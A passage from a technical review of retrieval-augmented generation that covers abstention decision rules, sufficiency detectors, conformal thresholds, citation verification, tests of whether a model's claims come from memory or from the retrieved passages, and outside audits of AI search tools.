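With c = 4, answering would have an expected value of 0.70 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.50, so the system should search again or abstain. Another search would have to raise the chance of sufficient context from 0.6 to 0.8 to reach the threshold for answering.

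The rule changes if only supported answers count. Without sufficient context, no answer can be supported, so the 40% success rate from memory and guesses no longer contributes to p. If all the correct answers with sufficient context are also supported, p falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. In the table, a correct but unsupported answer counts as a failure, with the same penalty as a wrong one.

| Cost of a failure | Threshold | Any correct answer counts (p = 0.70) | Only supported answers count (p = 0.54) |
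|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Answer | Answer |
| 2 | 0.67 | Answer | Search again or abstain |
| 4 | 0.80 | Search again or abstain | Search again or abstain |

With a penalty of 4, the system should now answer only if the chance of sufficient context is at least 0.89. An operator may think it too harsh to penalise a correct answer from memory as much as a wrong one. If a correct answer from memory counts as 0 instead, the expected value of answering in the example is 0.54 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.66, so the system still shouldn't answer.

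The same arithmetic gives the value of a better detector. If c = 4 again and every correct answer counts, an answer with sufficient context is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, and one without it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 4 = −2. A perfect detector would let the system answer only the 60% of questions with sufficient context, for an average value of 0.30 per question. A detector that is right 93% of the time on both kinds of context would give about 0.22.

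Another search is worthwhile if it adds more value than its delay and expense take away. With the perfect detector, raising the share of questions with sufficient context from 60% to 80% would raise the average value from 0.30 to 0.40. A search that did this would be worthwhile if its delay and expense took away less than a tenth of the value of a right answer.

All of this requires a probability, but a score that ranks contexts well may not be one. *AB-RAG* (2026) uses a single confidence value to decide both when to stop retrieving and when to abstain. With a commercial model on HotpotQA, 36.5% of the high-confidence answers matched the reference exactly, and none of the low-confidence ones did. The value separated better answers from worse ones, but even the high-confidence group's match rate was far below a threshold of 0.8. A builder can turn a score into a probability by running the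 system on questions with known answers and measuring how often it is right at each score level.

### Corrective RAG and Self-RAG

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) used a detector to control the search in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. A small evaluator gives each passage a score between −1 and 1, and two thresholds determine the next step:

- If at least one passage scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps the retrieved passages. It splits them into short strips and drops the irrelevant ones.
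- If every passage scores below the lower threshold, it discards them all, rewrites the question as keywords and searches the web.
- In all other cases, it combines the filtered passages with web results.

According to *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), the original thresholds for PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects, were 0.59 and −0.99. The system therefore discarded its passages only if they all scored near the minimum.

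On PopQA, the method raised accuracy from 52.8% to 59.8% with the same generator. Without the evaluator, adding web results to every question gave 53.8%, so the extra text alone explains little of the gain. The filtering matters more, since removing it lowered accuracy to 54.2%.

Corrective RAG's evaluator judged the quality of retrieved results correctly 84.3% of the time, but its training labels marked only whether a passage came from the right Wikipedia page. It scored 0.632 when Chen and colleagues used it to judge sufficiency. It also evaluates one passage at a time, so it can't detect when two passages together answer a question. Corrective RAG has no option to abstain, so the generator answers even if the web search finds nothing useful. A builder could add a second check after that search.

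In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained the generator itself to make such judgements. Before each sentence, the model outputs a marker indicating whether to retrieve. If it retrieves, it writes a candidate sentence from each passage separately. Further markers rate whether the passage is relevant, how well it supports the sentence (fully, partly or not at all), and how useful the response is. The system combines the probabilities of these markers with the probability of the sentence and keeps the best candidates.

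GPT-4 labelled examples of each marker, and a smaller model trained on those examples added markers to 150,000 texts. The generator then learned from these texts to write the markers along with ordinary text. An operator can change its behaviour without further training, for instance by giving support more weight or rejecting sentences marked as unsupported. In tests, giving support more weight made citations more precise but the writing less fluent.

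On a set of ambiguous questions, Self-RAG with 7 billion parameters had a citation precision of 66.9%, compared with 2.9% for the Llama 2 model it started from. Like Corrective RAG, Self-RAG has no marker for abstaining. It also writes each candidate sentence from a single passage, so it may fail when a sentence needs support from two passages.

### Training a model to abstain

Training can teach the generator to abstain, but the usual rewards discourage it. Many models learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This sets c = 0 in the decision rule, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that frontier models of the time typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got over 10% wrong. They rarely abstained even when the prompt stated a penalty as large as 100 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only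 above 99% confidence.

Training a model on examples of abstention doesn't necessarily make it abstain more. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions and replaced the answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. On MuSiQue, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Choosing the 400 at random instead gave similar results. The other 1,600 examples all contained an answer, which probably taught the model to answer more often.

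Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly, but some methods can cancel out a penalty for answering. They sample several responses to a question and compare each one's reward with the group's average. If every response is an answer, the penalty lowers all the rewards equally and doesn't affect the comparison. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives this as one possible reason for its inconclusive results. A separate model that selected which answers to show did better, raising both coverage and average value on the same set of candidate answers.

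Training can also make a model too cautious, as DeclineCraft found with models that refused many answerable questions. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) suggests that this happens because abstaining earns reward more easily than extracting an answer from difficult evidence. Its remedy is to add irrelevant passages to sufficient contexts during training, so that the model learns to answer even when the evidence is mixed with irrelevant text.

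*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains a model on contexts that grow step by step. For the F204 question, the model should abstain when it has only the 60-day clause, answer once it also has the notice with the sailing date, and give the same answer after a timetable is added. It gets credit only if it behaves correctly at every step, so a model that always answers or always abstains gets none.

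A refusal can also help the reader. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline, then name the missing information or ask a question. The ferry system could reply that it can't find the date of F204 and ask the passenger for it.

Chen and colleagues object that training on right and wrong answers teaches a model which questions it can answer, not what its passages contain. A model could earn full reward for a correct answer from memory even when the passages are irrelevant. One method they cite, GRACE, avoids part of this problem by including the sufficiency of the passages in the reward. They also object that the training has to be repeated for each new model and that later training can weaken its effect. A separate detector still works when the operator replaces the generator, although its probabilities need to be measured again.

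### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose a builder collects 99 questions with insufficient context, scores each context with a detector, and sets the threshold at the 90th lowest score. If the system answers only when a context scores above the threshold, it will answer at most 10% of new questions with insufficient context, on average.

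To see why, add the score of a new insufficient context to the other 99. If all 100 come from the same process, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It can beat the threshold only if it ranks among the top ten. In general, with n examples and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the sample is too small and the system can never answer. A 10% error rate requires at least nine examples, and a 1% rate requires at least 99.

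The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. A new retriever, an updated corpus or a change in users' questions can break this assumption. If the ferry company sets its threshold in a quiet month, the guarantee may fail after a storm, when hundreds of passengers ask about a situation that the corpus doesn't cover. The guarantee applies only to the average error rate over all insufficient contexts, so the rate could be much higher for one kind of question. It also doesn't limit how many sufficient contexts the system rejects.

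The examples used to set the threshold determine which error the guarantee controls. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses claims for which people have marked the supporting and contradicting passages. It sets one threshold for each kind of evidence and abstains when no retrieved passage meets either. Calibrating on supported claims limits how often the method misses all the support for a claim, but not how often it accepts a passage that doesn't support the claim.

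Guarantees about the answer itself are harder to obtain because a correct answer can take many forms. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that some methods therefore handle only structured tasks such as multiple choice, while others replace correctness with a looser test such as entailment. It also distinguishes a limit on the share of all questions answered wrongly from a limit on the share of given answers that are wrong. Users need the second limit. If a system answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them wrong, it answers only 5% of all questions wrongly, which may satisfy the first limit, but half the answers that users see are wrong.

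### What a check costs

Every check blocks some questions that the system could have answered. Chen and colleagues ran RINSE before each of their 12 generators and called the generator only when the score was high enough. On average, the share of insufficient contexts that received an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient contexts that received one also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

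Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often retrieval succeeds. If 800 of 1,000 questions have sufficient context, the check prevents about 25 answers that lack sufficient evidence but also blocks about 62 that have it. Under the values used above, with c = 4, preventing the 25 gains 50 points and blocking the 62 loses 31, so the check is worth having. With c = 1, it gains 5 points and loses 50.

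A detector tuned to catch nearly every question with missing context can reject most questions. *FinExam-10K* (2026) tested such a detector on finance exam questions, about half of which lacked necessary context. The detector caught 99.3% of those, and accuracy on the questions that the model still answered rose from 57.6% to 85.9%. But the model answered only 23.7% of the questions, because the detector also rejected 53.3% of the answerable ones. If the error rates stayed the same on the full benchmark, where about three-quarters of the questions are answerable, the detector would reject around 65% of all questions, and most of those would be answerable.

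Checks also add delay. RINSE took a median of 36.5 milliseconds, but 603 milliseconds or more in the slowest 5% of cases. Corrective RAG raised average generation time from 0.36 to 0.51 seconds, not counting the search. Sampling 20 answers to measure confidence takes far longer. A check can recover some of this time by avoiding unnecessary generation, and RINSE saved 13.3% of generation time in the test with 12 generators.

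A sufficiency check can't detect false evidence. When Setiawan's models had to reason about whether the passages were sufficient before answering, the share of questions they answered despite a planted error in the passages fell only from 41.6% to 37.8%. Comparing the answer with the model's answer without passages cut that share to 13.3%. But this comparison also lowered the share of questions answered with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%, because it rejects correct evidence whenever the evidence conflicts with a confident answer from the model's memory.

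## Checking the citations after the answer is written

After the generator writes an answer, a program can check each sentence against the source it cites. The sufficiency checks described above can't do this because they run before the answer is written.

### Four checks, in order

A citation can fail in four ways, each harder to check for than the last. The table applies the checks to the sentence "You have 60 days to claim a refund."

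| Check | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier belongs to a retrieved passage | The model cites passage 9 when the prompt contained only five. | The model cites the luggage page. |
| The passage supports the claim | The model cites the luggage page. | The passage is an automatic summary that turned "60 working days" into "60 days". |
| The original document supports the claim | The summary changed the limit. | The model wrote "60 days" from memory and then cited the clause because it agreed. |
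| The passage produced the claim | The model cited the clause without using it. | The clause itself is out of date. |

The first check is a lookup and needs no model. It also catches references the model wrote from memory, such as "Conditions of Carriage, clause 14", unless they happen to match a retrieved passage.

None of the checks works on a claim without a citation, so the program first has to list the claims. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had citations for the words "novel" and "the choice" but none for "three months". Every citation in such an answer could be correct even though the fact the user asked for has no source. *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* (2026) describes a system for legal documents that flags every statement without a link to a retrieved passage.

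Some fields, such as law, need further checks. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) scores legal citations on whether the source exists, whether the answer represents it faithfully, and whether it applies to the situation, since a model can describe a real law accurately and still apply it to the wrong situation.

### Entailment models and model judges

An entailment model can run the second check, with the builder setting the minimum score for accepting a citation. These models are small enough to run on every sentence, but many accept only about 512 tokens, so the rest of a long passage goes unchecked. A larger language model can run the check instead. It costs more, but it can process longer sources and use labels such as "partly supported".

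Whichever model does the checking, it has to look for support and not just for contradictions, unlike the tool that Bal and Puhan used.

Recent model judges agree with people on roughly eight or nine claims out of ten. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to label whether quotations fully supported, partly supported or did not support clinical claims. Two annotators also labelled 70 of the quotation-claim pairs. Their labels matched the model's on 91% and 89% of those pairs, and each other's on 91%. Whenever an annotator's label differed from the model's, the model's was stricter.

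*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges with an annotator on 102 claims, and agreement ranged from 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it treated borderline wording as overstatement.

Other studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini's kappa with the majority label of three annotators was 0.79–0.88 across five labelling tasks. In *LegalCiteTrust*, the judge's kappa with a legal expert was 0.82.

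Models used as judges do not always agree on whether a source supports a claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six models labelled the same citations, with an average kappa of 0.67 on factual support. GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of the citations it evaluated, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.4%, so the choice of judge alone could make a system look much better or worse. A person settled the 378 cases on which the models disagreed, and individual models matched that person's factual support labels in only 43–67% of them.

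Taking a majority vote among judges may not help. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), each judge has its own arbitrary threshold, and averaging several of these doesn't produce a correct one. A builder needs human-labelled examples, preferably from the system's own answers, to find out how strict a judge is.

A checker with a 10% error rate can reject as many good citations as bad ones. Suppose a system produces 1,000 citations, 900 of them good, and the checker is wrong about 10% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It rejects 90 of each, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Still, only 10 of the 820 citations that pass are bad, so checking reduces the share of bad citations from 10% to about 1%.

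### Falling back when an answer fails the check

A support check can also decide what the system does next. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, studied systems that return an answer together with a prediction of whether the passages support it. They scored these systems with two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of accepted answers that the passages support.
- **Recall** is the number of supported answers that the system accepts, divided by the number of questions that the passages can answer.

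Recall therefore falls when the checker rejects a good answer, and also when the generator fails to write one.

The researchers compared checking whether the passages contain an answer, before the model responds, with checking the finished answer. For generators with up to 10 billion parameters, a small entailment model did the second check. It scored each passage against a sentence of the form "The answer to the question … is …" and kept the highest score. The two larger generators checked their own answers.

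Checking after the answer was written worked better than checking before for all six generators, though often only slightly. For Qwen2.5 72B, F1, which combines precision and recall, was 67.7 with no check, 68.3 with a check before answering and 72.5 with a check afterwards. But the same model reached 72.3 when the prompt simply told it to reason about the passages first and reply "DONT KNOW" if they lacked the answer. For a large model, the main advantage of a separate check may be its adjustable threshold.

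In one experiment, when a check failed, the system discarded its answer and wrote a new one from memory. The table shows the gain in accuracy on biomedical questions, half of which had no passage containing the answer.

| Generator | Check before answering | Check after answering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4.3% | +8.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | +7.4% | +10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | +1.3% | +3.1% |
| Llama 3 3B | −0.1% | +2.3% |
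| Falcon 3 10B | +0.5% | +0.2% |
| Falcon 3 3B | 0.0% | +0.1% |

On two other sets of questions, where the passages contained the answer more than 80% of the time, most generators gained little or nothing.

This fallback raises accuracy but not supported accuracy, because no retrieved passage supports the new answer. A system that must cite its sources should search again or abstain. Filice and colleagues also tested passing the question to a larger model. That can help if the first generator misread the passages, but it can't supply evidence that the retriever missed.

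To decide when a model should abstain, Joren and colleagues combine the model's confidence with a judgment of whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. A later study replaced that judgment with a check of the finished answer. For Llama 3 8B on a set of real search questions, the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage was 67.3 with confidence alone, 70.1 with the sufficiency judgment added and 74.3 with the answer check instead. All these questions have short answers that a single passage can support. Longer answers are harder to accept or reject as a whole, because the passages may support only part of them.

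### Citations that point to a summary

If a model summarises the retrieved text and the generator then cites the summary, a support checker may compare the answer only with the summary and not with the source.

*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) measured the difference on 944 ambiguous factual questions. One of the compressors, based on the RECOMP method, rewrote five passages as a summary about 8% as long. The generator, Qwen2.5 7B, answered from the summary and cited it. Mody then scored each citation once against the summary and once against the original sentences.

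The summaries had no links to those sentences, so a program had to find them. It took the ten source snippets that shared the most words with the cited part of the summary and kept those that an entailment model classified as entailing that part. A citation with no remaining snippet got no credit.

| What the generator received | Share of original length | Citation precision against that text | Citation precision against the source |
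|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Selected original sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| RECOMP summary | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The share of unsupported claims showed the same gap, at 17% when the checker read the summaries and 88% when it read the recovered sources.

Mody warns that the same entailment model both selected the source snippets and scored the citations, so its errors could reinforce each other. There were no human labels to calibrate the scores. The search could also miss the source of a paraphrase or of a summary sentence that combines two snippets. On average, it found a source for only 41% of a summary's parts, so part of the gap between the scores against the summaries and those against the sources may reflect failed searches rather than false summaries. A different entailment model gave similar scores on 100 of the questions, 0.78 against the summaries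 and 0.13 against the sources, but it used the snippets the first model had selected. When it selected its own snippets, its score against the sources was 0.14.

The 0.12 is most fairly compared with 0.51, the score with the full passages. The 0.86 may be high partly because a short summary is easy to repeat. In two cases, the generator repeated a statement from a summary and cited that summary, which gave the reader no source to check. One answer said that Virginia has 34 state parks, and the other said that the retrieved documents didn't name a killer.

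Selecting original sentences avoids this problem because each sentence keeps its link to the source. But the share of expected short answers that appeared in the output fell from 0.34 with the full passages to 0.26 with the selected sentences.

Song and colleagues avoid the problem in another way. Their system searches short records that a model has extracted from the documents, but each record points to its original passage, and the generator receives only original text. On 100 sampled questions, answers written from the short records alone were correct 21% of the time, compared with 88% for answers written from detailed passages.

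### Finding out whether the model used the passage

The fourth check is whether the model's answer came from the retrieved passages, which the answer and passages alone can't show. Abbas and colleagues tested this by finding a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false value and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original.

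For example, when the starting year of the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866 in every passage, Qwen2.5 7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the passages. When the date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the same model took the absurd date from the passage and wrote that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967.

The researchers tested six models on 800 ambiguous factual questions, with five passages per question. Between 417 and 498 claims per model gave a clear result.

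| Model | Claims from memory | Claims from memory with a citation | Claims from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited claims from memory about as often as claims from the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence that a claim came from the passages. Larger Qwen models generally cited claims from memory more often, but Llama 3.1 8B did so more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so training matters as well.

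These percentages cover only claims whose value the retriever found. If the value is missing from the passages, there is nothing to replace, and a correct answer must come from memory, inference or luck. The share of all claims that come from memory could therefore be much higher when retrieval is poor.

### Why the measured rate changes

The results depend on how far the false date is from the true one.

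| Distance between the dates | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an absurd date may be showing good judgement, and it might have used the passage if the date had been plausible. The researchers therefore say the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and that it comes closest to testing provenance when the change is small. The best estimates for these two models are therefore the small-change results, 4.6% and 8.5%.

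An error in the first version of the test roughly doubled some of the rates. The program changed the text of the passages but not their titles. If a passage was titled "2016 Summer Olympics" and its text now gave the year as 2029, a model could take 2016 from the title, and the test would count that answer as memory. After the researchers corrected the titles and excluded questions that contained the original value, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Anyone who repeats the test has to change every copy of the original value.

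The rate also varied with the prompt. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 5.4% with no worked examples and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no significant difference.

In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave the passage's false date but added the true one and a note that the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages because they reported the passage's value. Leaving them out would raise this model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. When three annotators labelled 120 of the model's answers, their majority label matched the automatic one 83% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over answers with notes like these.

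### Detecting claims from memory

The replacement test needs a second answer to every question, so the researchers looked for a signal that needs less computation. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Four entailment models, applied to the answers of six language models, did no better than guessing at detecting when a model had answered from memory, with an average AUROC of 0.53. Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks can't detect this in principle, because the model cites a passage that agrees with its answer.

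That argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain this result, because the entailment models read the edited passages, which no longer contained the remembered value. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage with the claimed value, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did. A good support checker would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Instead, the entailment model gave the claims from memory a higher average support score (0.33) than the claims from the passages (0.21). So the experiment also shows that small entailment models can miss a wrong date, a serious weakness in the second check.

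The best signals come from comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed value. If the passages barely change the prediction, the model could probably have produced the value without them. This comparison reached an average AUROC of 0.79. Averaging over the whole sentence lowered it to 0.67–0.70, and removing one passage at a time gave about 0.61. A deployed system would do worse than 0.79 because the value to examine isn't identified in advance. For Qwen2.5 7B, checking every number in the answer instead lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67.

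The signal also doesn't show whether the model took a value from the passages, because it detects only whether the model could produce that value without them. Qwen2.5 7B could do so for 220 claims, but for 191 of them it still followed the edited passage.

If missing a claim the model made from memory is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging suspicious claims is worthwhile only when more than 1/(1 + c) of the flags are correct. If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is 50%, and the highest share any model reached was 45%. With c = 3, the threshold falls to 25%, and flagging reduced the weighted total of errors for three of the six models, by 3% to 32%. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which providers of closed models often don't expose. Builders can get more use from the replacement test itself by running it offline to compare generators.

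### How models choose a passage to cite

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalised citations differently, using Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a document that gave no evidence for it, and asked the question again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, they counted how often the model cited the altered document for it.

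| Document with the added phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

This shows that a model can cite a document because it contains a matching phrase, especially if the document is on the right topic. But Wallat and colleagues designed their test to provoke this error, so the 57% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary citations are post-rationalised. It is also the rate of citations without support, whereas the rates in Abbas and colleagues' replacement test are for answers that didn't depend on the passages.

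van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. In one example, the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asked for that capital. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket after its answer.

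Early layers mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurs in the document. Many components in the middle layers then contribute to the decision whether to cite, and later layers turn it into a preference for either a bracket or a full stop. Disrupting one middle component removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could restore it. The model's internal state at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the most important influences. The researchers conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer.

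The design may exaggerate the role of names. The irrelevant documents were random sentences about other subjects, so matching the name was enough to distinguish them from relevant ones. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would better test whether the model uses anything besides the name.

Strengthening the components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations in simple cases. On 6,808 questions that needed several documents, the same change raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%. So far, the method is a way to study how models cite, but it is not a practical way to fix their citations.

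### Four ways to repair citations

The table shows what each repair guarantees and what it can do if the retriever missed the refund clause.

| Repair | Guarantee | If the retriever missed the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only retrieved identifiers | Every citation leads to a real passage. | The claim has no citation or an irrelevant one. |
| Force exact quotations | Every marked quotation occurs in the passages. | The model can quote only other text. |
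| Remove unsupported claims | Every remaining claim passed the checker. | The claim disappears, even if it is true. |
| Search again and revise | None | A second search may find the clause. |

The system can allow only retrieved identifiers, either by blocking every identifier that isn't in the prompt or by deleting invalid ones afterwards. This makes the first check unnecessary but doesn't affect the other three.

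Song and colleagues go further, with an attribution step meant to drop reported documents that don't support the finished answer. It more than halved the list, but the share of invalid documents on it fell only from 77.4% to 76.0%. The two measurements come from slightly different sets of questions, but they suggest the step removed valid and invalid documents at almost the same rate.

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that forces a model's quotations to be exact, for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where a paraphrase may not be acceptable. Once the model opens a square bracket, the program blocks every token except those that continue an exact passage from the retrieved text or close the bracket.

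With this method, 98–100% of the quotations were exact, compared with 37–96% when the models were only asked to quote. The few failures came from tokens that combined the bracket with a letter and so didn't trigger the block. With five passages in the context, an answer took more than four seconds, compared with less than one without the constraint.

The guarantee covers only the text inside the brackets, and an exact quotation can still be the wrong one. If passengers have 60 days to report a lost bag, the model could quote "within 60 days" from the luggage page in an answer about refunds. Signé and colleagues' prompt allowed the reply "No answer", but they supplied the correct passage in every test, sometimes with four irrelevant ones, so their results don't show what happens after a failed search.

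**Removing unsupported claims** works even when the evidence is missing, but it can remove a lot of correct information. In the medical evaluation by Kim and colleagues, a strict filter would have deleted roughly two-thirds of the required statements that GPT-4o covered. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues criticise methods that confuse support in the retrieved text with factual accuracy (*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). If its purpose allows, a system can instead keep unsupported claims and label them as unsupported.

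This repair may also lower common quality scores. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that unrestricted frontier models generally came closer to the reference answers on scientific questions, but did so by using memory instead of the retrieved text. Restrictions before and after generation made the systems report their sources more accurately.

RARR (2023), mentioned earlier, searches again and revises the answer. Later methods, such as CiteFix (2025), reassign citations in a finished answer. Of the four repairs, only a new search can bring in a document that the first search missed.

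Wallat and colleagues call citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, since the source played no part in the original answer. That is true if the text stays the same, but if the new search leads the system to change the draft's 30 days to 60, the corrected number does come from the cited clause.

### Whether an unused source matters to the reader

Suppose the model writes from memory that passengers have 60 days to claim a refund, then cites the clause that confirms it. Abbas and colleagues argue that such a passage lacks "confirmatory power". This seems wrong for a passenger who only wants to verify the claim, because the clause gives the same limit however the model arrived at its answer, and the passenger can rely on it when claiming the refund. People often write down a fact they remember and look up the source afterwards. If the model learned the limit from a different source,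 the agreement between the two sources adds some evidence.

Leaving a retrieved source unused is a problem when that source contradicts the answer. Suppose the retriever returns last year's conditions, which set a limit of 30 days, and the current ones, which set a different limit. A model that learned the 30-day limit in training can cite last year's conditions, and the citation will pass any check of whether the cited passage supports the claim. A passenger who opens the link will find the same number and have no reason to look further. A checker can reduce this risk by comparing each claim with all the retrieved passages and reporting any that contradict it.

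Some organisations also need to know that an answer came from an approved document. In aircraft maintenance, for example, technicians have to follow the approved manual, so an answer that only happens to match the manual today isn't good enough.

The operator's main concern is what happens when the documents change. If the ferry company extends the limit to 90 days, a model that relies on memory may still write 60 while citing the new clause. A support check should catch the mismatch, but the entailment models that Abbas and colleagues tested often missed changes of this kind. The operator can test for this in advance by changing the limit in a copy of the corpus and asking the question again.

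## Auditing public systems from the outside

Journalists, regulators and customers often have to judge a system that someone else built. They can't run the builder's three tests of the generator, which require control over the passages, so they have to rely on the answer and its links.

### What an outsider can see

A public search tool usually shows an answer and some links, but not the queries it sent, the passages it retrieved or the ones it dropped before writing. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same 120 questions to ten tools, and the share of answers with citations ranged from 80.8% for Google AI to 100% for Grok and Perplexity. An answer without links may come from memory or from pages that the tool read but didn't cite, so it isn't always clear whether the tool searched.

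An outsider can't calculate recall@k from the tool's links, because they are not a list of what it retrieved. An ordinary search for the same question doesn't reveal the retrieved pages either. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the summaries that Google generates above its search results. On average, 29.8% of the domains that an overview cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

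### A procedure for an outside audit

1. **Choose the questions before seeing any answers.** Questions from real users are best. Ask each one several times in a fresh session, because the answers vary. According to TechSpot, Google sometimes generates different overviews for the same query seconds apart. Save the answers, the links and a copy of every cited page.
2. **Split each answer into claims.** Include the claims without a citation. This step is easy to get wrong: the program that Xu and colleagues used missed at least one fact in 62 of 100 overviews that people checked.
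3. **Open every link.** Record whether the page loads and whether it is the page that the answer names.
4. **Judge support.** Keep separate counts for claims that the page supports, claims that it contradicts, claims that it doesn't mention, and claims that nobody can check because the page is unreadable. An automatic checker can do much of this if people check a sample of its verdicts.
5. **Search for a page that would have supported each unsupported claim.** Use the publisher's own site and an ordinary search engine, and note when the page appeared.

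The last step is the only one in which the auditor looks for documents the tool may have missed. Suppose the ferry company's public assistant writes "60 days" and links to the luggage page, and the auditor then finds the refund clause on the company's site. A retrieval miss is one of several plausible explanations.

| Possible cause | What the auditor can try |
|---|---|
| The search missed the clause. | Ask again in the clause's own words. If the assistant now cites the clause, its index contains it. |
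| The index doesn't contain the clause. | Check when the page appeared and whether the site blocks the tool's crawler, the program that collects pages. |
| The search found the clause, but the model cited the wrong page. | Paste the clause into the question. If the assistant still cites the luggage page, the generator is at fault. |
| The model answered from memory. | Ask about a detail that changed recently. |
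| The luggage page has changed since the assistant read it. | Compare archived copies. |

None of these tests is conclusive. Rewording the question changes both what the retriever searches for and what the generator reads, and a model that cites a pasted clause correctly might still overlook it among ten other passages. A page may also be missing for reasons other than a ranking error. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that websites blocking Google's AI crawler are significantly less likely to appear among the citations of generative search tools than in ordinary results.

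If the auditor finds no supporting page, the model may have invented the claim, or the source may be somewhere the auditor can't search.

### What each audit counts

Audits of public tools have reported failure rates from about 11% to more than 60%, but they measure different failures. Xu and colleagues examined Google's overviews in March and April 2026, and the AI company Oumi examined them in a separate study that year. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers overviews on medical questions.

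Two older audits concern news. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in which Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search tools. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, one of its members, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

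| Audit | Unit | What counts as a failure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claim | No readable page cited anywhere in the overview supports the claim, or the cited pages conflict over it | Language model |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Statement with a citation | The pages cited for the statement don't support it | Entailment model |
| Oumi | Whole overview | The linked pages don't fully support it | AI tools |
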